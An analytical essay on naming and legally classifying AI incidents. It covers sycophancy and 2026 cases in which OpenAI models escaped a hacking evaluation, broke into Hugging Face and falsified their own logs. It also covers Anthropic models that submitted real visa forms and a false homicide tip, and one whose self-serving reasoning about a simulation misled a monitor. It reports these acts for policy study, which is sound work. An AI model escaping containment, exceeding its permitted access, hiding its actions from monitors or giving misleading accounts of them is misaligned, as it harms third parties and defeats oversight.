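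"False output" is a duller term, but it is probably the best of the four for an incident record. It describes something people can check before they know the cause, much as a device report can list a false negative before anyone has investigated. A false output can also be enough for a legal complaint, without any theory of why the model produced it. After ChatGPT falsely told a Norwegian man that he had killed his children, the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority that OpenAI had broken the European rule requiring personal data to be accurate.

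"False output" is too broad a term, because it covers an invented birthday, a misread document and a joke taken seriously, which need different repairs. *Medicine for artificial intelligence* (2025) goes to the other extreme with a manual of 45 AI "disorders", modelled on psychiatry's, that splits hallucination into several conditions such as faulty retrieval and misread prompts. The split could help engineers, but calling a fault a disease makes it sound even more like something that happened to the product. The manual was drafted with the help of language models and without an expert panel, and its makers have yet to measure whether two people would give the same diagnosis.

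### Experiments on labels and blame

The argument that a name shifts blame rests mostly on intuition so far, although some experiments come close to testing it. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), researchers randomly assigned 470 people to watch one of three short videos about language models, or no video. People who saw the models presented as companions attributed more mental capacities to them, such as having intentions. The researchers didn't measure whom participants would blame for a mistake, and a whole video is a much stronger influence than a single word.

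An earlier experiment measured responsibility directly, but for art. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) described an AI system to some people as a tool and to others as an agent, and the wording changed how people divided credit and responsibility among those involved. This result makes the critics' worry plausible, but people may judge a harmful medical answer quite differently from a painting, and "hallucination" may not make a system seem like an agent.

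People who use the same word for a failure can still blame different parties. When the economist in the 2025 blog post published results on invented citations, experienced users replied that the study had tested only GPT-4o, a model they considered too weak to bother with. Everyone in that exchange used the word "hallucination", but the critics blamed the person who had chosen the model. To isolate the effect of the label, researchers could show people the same account of a chatbot's harmful answer, vary only the name for the fault, and ask who should pay compensation.

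### Sycophancy

*Sycophancy* means telling users what they want to hear. AI safety researchers brought the term into the field, and staff at Anthropic published measurements of it in 2022 and 2023. The name is unflattering, and a developer's own researchers helped to spread it, which is further evidence that companies do not always use mild terms for their products' failures.

The public learned the word "sycophancy" from an OpenAI mistake. On 25 April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon shared examples of it praising terrible ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. That May, it wrote that the model had also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another reward that had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt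 something was slightly off, but the numerical results looked good and OpenAI released the update.

OpenAI's pre-release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, although the term and methods for measuring it had existed for years. Naming a failure is therefore not enough if nobody measures it. Counting hallucinations would not have been a substitute, because a model can encourage a ruinous business plan without stating anything false.

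Lawyers and officials soon took up "sycophancy", a term from research papers, to describe something a company might have to answer for. Seven lawsuits filed in California in November 2025 alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, and treated the sycophancy as a product defect. A month later, dozens of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI and other developers about sycophantic and delusional outputs. They asked for outside audits and incident-reporting procedures.

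### AI psychosis

Østergaard, who had objected to "hallucination", also suggested in 2023 that chatbots might set off delusions in people prone to psychosis. The phrase "AI psychosis" became common in the press and on social media in 2025, after reports of people who came to believe during long conversations that they had made a great discovery or that the chatbot was conscious. "AI psychosis" is not a recognised diagnosis. Many of the reports describe delusions without the other usual signs of psychosis, such as hearing voices or disordered thinking, so "AI-associated delusions" would be more accurate.

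The term "AI psychosis" also implies that AI caused the illness, which is hard to establish in any one case. Some of the people it describes might have become ill anyway, and someone who is already becoming ill may spend more time with a chatbot. The term "adverse event", by contrast, leaves the cause open.

"Psychosis" describes what happened to the user, and "sycophancy" describes what the model did. The lawsuits mostly avoid confusing the two by describing what a particular person came to believe and what the chatbot wrote in reply. The attorneys general were less careful when they wrote of "delusional outputs", which attributes a user's symptom to the product. Separate codes for the two, as in medical device reports, would let a regulator see how often they occur together.

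## The OpenAI and Hugging Face breach and the legal definitions of a reportable incident

In the summer of 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) called this "an unprecedented cyber incident". California requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but a state official said the breach did not qualify. OpenAI did notify the European Union, where lawyers still disagree about whether it had to.

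### The breach and its disclosure

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, so it had turned off the safeguards that normally stop them from doing so. The models inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in to get them. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and another was a more capable research prototype that OpenAI says it never intended to release. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to break into another company.

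Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own and announced it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI later found that the models had also used exposed login details to enter four accounts on other services. It has since deactivated the prototype.

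OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, study the models' behaviour, and the groups published their findings in late August. They could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. They found that the AI agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs, which matters under California's law.

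California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and then served OpenAI with a subpoena (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). On 16 November he sued the company, alleging that its lack of safeguards had led to the breach (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). A reporting threshold only determines whether a developer has to tell the state about an event, so California could sue OpenAI even though the breach fell below it.

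### California's definition, element by element

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of "frontier models", which it defines by the very large amount of computing power used to train them. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of critical safety incident. To qualify, an event must meet every element of at least one kind.

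| Kind of incident | Facts of the breach | Words that decide the result |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), or their theft or alteration, resulting in death or bodily injury | No reported theft of weights, and no injury | "death or bodily injury" |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | A cyberattack by models that had evaded control, but no known damage on the required scale | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage |
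| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | Very probably a loss of control, but no injury | "death or bodily injury" |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Agents falsified their logs during a hacking evaluation | The evaluation setting and the increase in risk |

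The Hugging Face breach comes close to fitting the second kind. A catastrophic risk must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The breach seems to match the last two. It falls short only on the scale of the damage, which under the law does not include a fall in a company's share value.

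The third kind covers a loss of control over a model that slightly hurts one person, but not one in which the model breaks into another company's production database and nobody is hurt. Adding property damage to this part of the definition might have covered the break-in, because SB 53 defines property to include intangible property. Lawyers could still argue about whether copied data and a repair bill amount to damage.

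SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" twice, with different meanings. Under the second definition, in the part that protects whistleblowers, the theft of a model's weights counts if it causes death, injury or damage to property, so the legislators had considered property damage in at least that case. Neither definition counts property damage caused by loss of control, so the second, broader one would not have covered the breach either.

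Only the fourth kind of incident requires no injury or damage, and it is the only one that arguably applied. The law excludes an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, and OpenAI had designed its evaluation to elicit hacking. KQED described the exclusion too broadly when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. If a model falsified its logs to hide from OpenAI, that could be reportable even during a test.

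OpenAI could reasonably argue that a test that asks models to find complex ways of attacking a system may also invite them to avoid its monitors. It could also question whom the agents were trying to deceive when they falsified the logs. Even if both points went against the company, somebody would have to decide whether the behaviour showed "materially increased catastrophic risk", and SB 53 gives no way to measure that. The legal research group LawAI concludes that it is "far from clear" whether the breach triggered a duty to report.

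State officials sounded more certain. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". He spoke before METR and Redwood Research published their finding about the logs later that month. The office later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies, which is true but does not explain which element was missing. A short written explanation would help developers classify the next case.

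Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach. That bill would have covered incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, for example because a model acted autonomously without a user's request. Wiener is probably right, because that wording didn't require anyone to be hurt first.

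### New York's shorter deadline

New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law both take effect on 1 January 2027. They will not settle the argument, because they use the same four kinds of incident in almost identical words. If the breach happened again in 2027, lawyers in all three states could have the same dispute about falsified logs and catastrophic risk.

The deadlines differ more. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report after "discovering the critical safety incident". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. Under both laws, if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

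Suppose an engineer discovers on a Monday that a model has falsified its logs to avoid monitoring, and the company's lawyers decide three weeks later that this was a critical safety incident. In California, the company could argue that the 15 days began with the lawyers' decision. In New York, the attorney general could argue that the engineer knew enough on the Monday and that the report was due that Thursday. New York's rule makes it harder to delay a report by delaying its classification, as medical device manufacturers can do fairly easily by taking months to verify an event.

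### The EU's definition and the code of practice

The EU's AI Act has a separate reporting duty for providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. Article 55 tells them to report serious incidents to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, "without undue delay" (act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to at least one of these outcomes:

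- death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This threshold is lower than California's, since serious harm to a single company's property could be enough, but the breach does not clearly meet it. Nobody died or fell ill, and Hugging Face is probably not critical infrastructure. The exposure of personal data could infringe a fundamental right. However, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, the Commission's draft guidance, written mainly for high-risk AI systems, counts only significant, large-scale interference with such rights. The breach might still qualify as serious harm to property, but the Act does not say whether a compromised database counts.

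The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI has signed, replaces "without undue delay" with specific deadlines. The first report is due within two days of learning that a model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for the other kinds of harm. The Act's list of outcomes doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches.

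The disagreement is mainly about this mismatch. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, consider it unclear whether OpenAI had to report the breach, because it led to none of the outcomes listed in the Act. They note that the Commission's guidelines treat cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but are not binding. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

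Another dispute is over how the Act treats unreleased models. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* explains that the duties in Article 55 apply once a provider has placed a model on the market. OpenAI said that the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before release. This exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) reports that nobody is sure how that limit applies when a model escapes from a test meant to be contained.

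The choice of verb can therefore affect the legal result. When 15 American states demanded answers from OpenAI, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* stated that the company had "released" an experimental model. If that were true, OpenAI would lose one of its best arguments in Europe. The wording may be loose, since OpenAI describes the model as a prototype used only internally.

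The argument for a duty to report seems slightly stronger in this case. GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, and OpenAI's wording suggests that the company had already released that model. The Commission wrote the guidelines and will probably follow them when it enforces the Act, even if a court doesn't have to. If the breach had involved only an unreleased prototype, the argument would be much weaker, though the damage to Hugging Face could have been the same.

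A developer that is unsure whether an incident is reportable has good reasons to report it to the EU. The Commission says a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Failing to report can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance*. OpenAI also filed a report about a German wiki that its agents had hijacked, although The Next Web points out that no measurable harm had been found. In California, the maximum penalty for not reporting is $1 million, which is small for a company of OpenAI's size.

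OpenAI faced further scrutiny after reporting the incident. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says that the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August and sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August. The office had found the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which cites a Euronews report. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

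### Who decides first, and who can object

Under all three laws the developer makes the first classification. They differ mainly in what the authorities can do if they disagree.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
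| Who can penalise a failure to report | Attorney general, through a court | Attorney general, through a court | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
| Do near misses count? | Only some cases of deception | Only some cases of deception | Not under the Act's definition |

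Developers explain on California's reporting form why an incident qualifies, but SB 53 does not require them to record events they considered but decided not to report. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". If the state receives no reports, officials cannot tell whether nothing serious has happened or developers have classified every event as minor. If developers had to keep a list of the events they rejected, with a sentence explaining each decision, an official could check a sample.

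Other people can also report an event to the state. Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center offers an online form for developers and members of the public, so someone at a company that a model broke into could file a report. But Cal OES must review developers' reports and only "may" review the public's. SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks if they tell the attorney general that their company has broken the law. This protection could matter more than the public form, because an employee may be the only person outside management who knows about an event.

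SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no express power to demand a developer's records or overrule its classification of an event. The attorney general can sue, but would first need to learn of the event. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the EU's AI Office can request documents, and the Commission can evaluate a model itself and restrict access to it. The EU is therefore better placed to challenge a developer's classification, even though its definition of a reportable incident is no clearer.

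Outsiders cannot check the labels in either state. The reports are exempt from public records laws, and the public will see only anonymised totals once a year, from 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. By contrast, anyone can read the source articles in the AI Incident Database. Some secrecy is reasonable because a report could describe an unfixed security flaw, but that reason becomes weaker once the flaw is fixed.

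Newsom's office answered critics by pointing out that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". But the annual review the law requires covers only the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine which companies have to report, not which events. The legislature can still amend the definition of an incident at any time, but nobody has a standing duty to recommend changes to it. New York's office will be able to recommend any change to the RAISE Act in its annual report.

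### The federal measures of October 2026

No US federal law clearly requires developers to report an event like the Hugging Face breach. In October, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions on live websites, a new White House task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the task force then put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials.

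The next day, the federal standards body NIST, the National Security Agency and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. Using the administration's vocabulary, the agencies defined a "super intelligence control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or on how far it can act without human oversight.

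The Hugging Face breach easily fits this definition because the models took significant actions that nobody had told them to take and broke out of their isolated test environment. It counts even though nobody was hurt, one model was an unreleased prototype and the event began in an evaluation. It would also have counted if the escape had never affected anyone outside OpenAI. The one complication is that OpenAI had instructed the models to hack, so a developer in a similar case might describe more of the models' behaviour as instructed than an outsider would.

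The agencies separate a control incident, in which the AI is the source of the problem, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its data is the target. The breach was both. But an incident caused mainly by an attacker's instructions does not count as a control incident, even if an agent obeys them, as when instructions were hidden in an email in the demonstration with Microsoft's Copilot. The distinction is useful because the two problems need different fixes, although investigators may need time to find out which one they have.

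Near misses have their own category, the *control near-miss*, which is an event that did not become an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. For example, an agent might find a way out of its test environment and start to use it before a monitor shuts it down. The AI Incident Database would usually leave this out and the OECD would probably call it a hazard, but the federal agencies would like it reported.

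The practices also include preserving evidence, keeping tamper-resistant logs, reconstructing what the agents did and looking for root causes before restarting a system. The first two were especially relevant to OpenAI because logs had been falsified. However, the practices are voluntary, and the White House did not define "immediately" or say what would happen to a developer that ignored the demand. Until Michael's process is ready, the definition has no deadline or penalty.

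### How broad the threshold should be

The main argument for a narrow threshold is that officials can read only a limited number of reports. For medical devices, deaths are the only category in which the FDA routinely reviews every report. AI agents can take thousands of actions a day, and many small departures from instructions do no harm. If every departure had to be reported, officials could miss the next Hugging Face breach among the minor errors, much as a broad medical term can hide an emergency. Classifying all these events would also take up safety staff's time.

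This problem seems manageable for breaches of outside organisations. Besides Hugging Face and the German wiki, OpenAI's agents entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal, an Anthropic model gained access to three organisations, and Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. That makes nine organisations. Even if the true number were ten times higher, a state office could read 90 reports a year. The comparison with the FDA is weak because only a few companies build frontier models, while thousands make medical devices.

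The same cases show how a narrow threshold can allow late disclosure. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month before telling the Australian government about the Medicare portal, and then sent an email to a general public inbox. It later apologised. Google took nearly two months to tell the public about the Gemini incidents, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for a comment. Fischer and Presta find that no American breakout has clearly met the states' definition. That definition would therefore probably not have sped up either disclosure.

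*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The second recommendation is easier to accept, because developers are most likely to test dangerous abilities before release, often with safeguards turned off. A law that doesn't cover this period leaves out some of the most informative events.

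Near misses are harder to handle because there could be so many. A sensible rule would require prompt reports of actual breaches and quarterly summaries of near misses. Large developers in California already send the state quarterly summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, and these could include near misses. But summaries may not reach the people who need them. Surgeons, for example, could not see the FDA's summary reports of stapler malfunctions. The state would need to publish enough detail for other developers to recognise the same weakness in their own systems.

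For actual breaches, the simplest threshold would be whether a model entered or changed someone else's system without permission, regardless of damage. People can usually establish this within days, without the developer having to estimate catastrophic risk. This threshold would cover the Hugging Face breach whether or not OpenAI had released the models. It would also cover some trivial cases, such as a model logging into an abandoned account, but developers could report those on a short form. Deception inside the developer's own systems would still need a separate category, preferably without the requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk.

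Not all developers want the narrowest possible rule. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company may have changed its mind about the risk. It also had commercial reasons to ask, since it had already disclosed its own breach and a stricter law would make competitors disclose theirs. Whatever the motive, the request should be judged on its wording.

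A broader duty to report could make the reports less candid. Hoefer points out that an honest account of what failed and when engineers knew would be as useful to someone suing the company as to someone trying to prevent a repeat. GovAI suggests trying "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give developers some legal protection for early and candid reports. That protection would need to cover only the use of the report in court, not the breach itself. Otherwise, a developer could escape responsibility for a serious failure by reporting it first.

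## Anthropic's report on unintended model actions

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that Claude had acted on real websites in ways the company had not wanted. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) calls these events "unintended model actions" and describes their real-world impact as "minimal". The Philadelphia police, who had received a false murder tip from one of the models, described that event in more serious terms. Anthropic chose its own terms for its product's behavior, held the records and conducted the investigation.

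### The visa forms and the murder tip

Anthropic sorts the behaviour into four groups:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting round a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token
- using services that shorten web addresses to get past limits on Claude's tool for fetching pages

The two best-known cases are in the second group. In one, Anthropic was testing whether a model could fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it, as Hoefer recounts. It did this 20 times, once in May and 19 times in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The applications were incomplete. The department had processed none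 of them and said its systems were never compromised.

The other case began on 18 July with Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Its job was to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then perform them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the public can send the police information about unsolved killings. The model filed a tip, writing as someone who might know about a case. The tip was marked as spam.

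Anthropic did not name the organisations involved, partly because they had asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The public can compare two accounts of the tip only because the police issued their own statement.

### From the event to the disclosure

Anthropic found the tip in late September and told the police on 7 October, a date given in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. That was 81 days after the model sent it. The police complained of a delay of about two months in detecting and reporting the tip, and most of the delay was in detecting it. A legal deadline that starts when the developer discovers an event would not have shortened the roughly ten weeks before Anthropic found the tip. It might have shortened the time after that, since Anthropic took at least a week to tell the police and New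 York's new law will allow 72 hours. But that law requires a report to the state, not to whoever received the false tip.

The slow detection is surprising because Anthropic had just searched its records for similar problems. It had already disclosed that Claude models broke into outside systems during hacking tests, and it wanted to find any other cases. According to Anthropic's 9 September description, software searched about 481 million transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did, for signs of internet access. It flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found four break-ins, all of which Anthropic already knew about, and nothing else as severe. The false tip came to light only later that month. Perhaps the search did not include its transcript, or perhaps the reviewing model passed over it because nobody had broken into anything. If the second explanation is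 right, the search missed the tip because of how it defined a serious event, much as GSK's text search missed suicidal patients whose records used other words.

Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has checked its security and monitoring, according to a summary on the Korean developers' forum PyTorchKR, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). The company also thinks it could have avoided some of the failures by stating the target, the permitted actions and the network limits more clearly in each task. It adds that people give models vague tasks every day, so it needs training and automatic filters that work even when the instructions are poor. Cutting off the internet is a strong measure for evaluations, but some of the events came from the company's internal use of Claude, where staff may well need the web.

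### "Unintended", "persistence" and "minimal"

"Unintended" describes what Anthropic wanted, which is the part of the story least in doubt, since nobody suspects the company of trying to mislead homicide detectives. The word is true of both cases, but it leaves open whether Anthropic should have expected the result, and so it hides what looks like a difference between them. A developer would be fairly surprised to see a model look for a real government form after a practice one fails. But a developer who tells a model to invent and perform tasks on random live web pages can expect some of those pages to have forms that matter to somebody.

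There is still a good case for the word. It doesn't commit Anthropic to a theory of why the model acted as it did, just as "adverse event" doesn't commit a doctor to blaming the drug. A broad term also lets a company report small oddities, such as the trick with shortened web addresses, that it might keep to itself if it had to call each one something like a "security breach". Under the known laws, Anthropic probably did not have to publish any of this.

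According to the PyTorchKR summary, Anthropic calls most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude could not finish a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. This describes the visa applications well but the police tip badly, because nothing seems to have stood in the model's way there. In ordinary speech, persistence is also a virtue. A month earlier, Anthropic had used "recklessness" for a tendency to keep trying to solve a task "even when this could lead to harm", a definition that overlaps a great deal with that of persistence. "Recklessness" seems at least as accurate for sending a made-up murder tip to the police, which could lead to harm, though Anthropic could reasonably argue that the word is too strong for a shortened web address.

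The judgement of "minimal" impact has a factual basis, since the State Department processed no applications and the tip went into spam. But it reflects the results more than what might have happened. If a detective had believed the tip, the same action could have wasted days of work or sent the police to an innocent person's door. Anthropic also ranks the events as significantly less severe than the earlier break-ins "from an alignment and security perspective". (Alignment means how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers want.) That seems right for the form submissions. It is harder to judge for the first group, which involved running commands on someone else's server through a software flaw, something most people would call hacking.

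The grouping has the same weakness as a broad preferred term. "Submitting a sensitive form" covers both an unfinished visa application and a fabricated statement about a killing, and the label doesn't indicate that the second was false. Anthropic grouped the events by what Claude did, which helps engineers fix the behaviour. Someone overseeing the company would probably also want them grouped by who was affected, which would put all the events involving government websites together.

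### A label that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's handling of the earlier break-ins is the best evidence of how far to trust its first description of an incident. In each of those tests, the company had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. On 30 July, Anthropic wrote that the incidents were "closer to operational failures", and that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. The main support for that explanation was Claude's written reasoning, which kept referring to a simulation.

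In September Anthropic withdrew that description and called the behaviour misalignment. It had looked most closely at Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library most people use to install Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database. Researchers at Anthropic re-ran the model from different points in the episode and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the environment was real hardly changed the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model that saw individual pieces of the original evidence without the preceding context were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system.

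Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue, and wrote that the company should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on its own statements. In effect, Anthropic had taken its term word for word from the model. One of its automatic monitors made the same mistake when Anthropic tested it on the transcript, and classified the actions as harmless because of the talk of a simulation.

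Anthropic deserves credit for the correction. "Operational failure" implied that the fault was in an easily fixed network setting, while "misalignment" implies that it is in the product. A company that chose labels purely out of self-interest would have kept the first one. The first label had some basis, since Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. But for nearly six weeks the public had only the milder description, and outsiders could not have corrected it without the transcripts.

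Later in October the company used a third word, "unsanctioned", which the UK's AI Security Institute had already used in its own report. The institute had tested Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on, and in nine of 43 runs the model did things that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls these "unsanctioned actions" and defines them as going beyond the intended scope of the evaluation. The word is slightly better than "unintended" because readers can check permission against the instructions, provided somebody wrote down what was allowed, but have to take an intention on trust.

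### How the police, the press and researchers described the events

The police called the message a "false homicide tip", which describes the message and its error without claiming why the model sent it. They also pointed out that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families". This judges severity by the website's purpose, whereas Anthropic had judged it by what happened next. Both approaches are fair, but they give different answers here.

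Reporters mostly chose words that suggest deceit. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) uses the phrase "fabricated tip". Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, described the model as "posing as a person", and Viviani (2026), in *Anthropic Claude AI model sends fake homicide tip to Philadelphia police*, wrote that it "posed as someone with information". These phrases accurately describe the text of the tip and tell readers something that "sensitive form" leaves out. They also make it easy to imagine a motive, but a model making up an example of how someone might use a tip form would produce much the same text.

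The *New York Times*, as quoted in Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026), described agents "acting on their own". The phrase is correct if it means that nobody told the model to submit the real visa form, but it is misleading for the tip, because Anthropic's task had asked the model to think of something to do on the page and do it. It shifts responsibility from the people who designed the test towards the software, further than Anthropic did. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, used "bypassed", which implies a barrier and suits the third and fourth groups.

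Outside researchers have tended to use stronger language for the 2026 incidents. GovAI wrote of "rogue AI agents", though it was describing break-ins at companies and wrote before Anthropic's October disclosure. Hoefer prefers the new federal term, "control incident", for the visa applications. He argues that the system was the source of the problem, because nobody hacked the model and it crossed from a practice environment into a live government process. "Control incident" is the most informative of these terms about cause, but how well it fits depends on the strength of the evidence that there was a boundary and that the model crossed it.

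### The police tip under seven definitions

The definitions from earlier sections give several different answers for the tip.

| Definition | Result for the police tip | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Incident, probably as near harm | Whether the police lost any time over it |
| OECD | Probably a hazard | The same question, since an incident needs actual harm |
| AIAAIC | Incident | Little, because potential harm is enough |
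| California and New York laws | Not reportable | Nothing that would change the result |
| EU "serious incident" | Probably not | Whether the tip accused a real person |
| Federal "control incident" | Unclear | Whether the action was uninstructed, and which limit it broke |

Under the AI Incident Database's definitions, the tip probably counts as near harm because marking it as spam stopped it, much as the bank employee stopped the payment to a scammer. It would not count as an incident under California's law, because it caused no injury or large-scale damage and the model misled the police, not its developer. Nor would it count under New York's law, which was not yet in force.

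The federal definition is the hardest to apply because it depends on the instructions and limits Anthropic had set. Haiku's instructions arguably covered filling in the form, and if Anthropic had set no rule against submitting things, there was no limit to compromise. A developer that gives vague instructions could therefore have fewer control incidents than a careful one. The visa applications meet the definition much more easily because the practice environment was a limit. So the definition may well include one of these events and exclude the other, even though Anthropic files both under one heading.

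*Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that the White House task force called its demand for immediate disclosure "not optional". To comply, a company would first have to decide whether it had anything to report.

### AI incidents in companies' financial filings

Anthropic's report looks more open compared with what companies usually publish. Companies listed in the United States must describe their material risks in filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and they can be liable for misleading statements. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) matched 307 AI incidents to 21 listed companies and looked for them in the companies' later filings. The filings specifically identified four of the incidents (1.3%) within a year.

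In a larger study, *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested whether companies had at least warned of the right kind of harm. They took 1,901 incidents for which the company involved had filed reports both before and after, and used language models to sort the incidents and warnings into the MIT scheme's 24 risk types. The models' labels agreed closely with a human coder's (a kappa of 0.92 on 100 incidents).

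| Was the type of risk in the filings? | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Both before and after the incident | 44.5% |
| Only after | 5.2% |
| Only before | 0.4% |
| Neither | 50.0% |

The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents, and only 1% led to a change in the risk section that referred to the incident. Filings covered the risk type for 67% of system failures, such as errors and attacks, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the flow of information. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a kind of harm that Google's owner, Alphabet, had warned of in its filings. The filings had no matching warning for changes to Google's search that same month, which cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%.

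The share of incidents with no matching warning falls from 50% with 24 risk categories to 42% with seven broader ones, and to 26% if a warning about any AI harm counts. Counting the other incidents as "covered" may overstate how well the companies warned about them, because nearly half of the valid matches rest on a general sentence about the company's AI.

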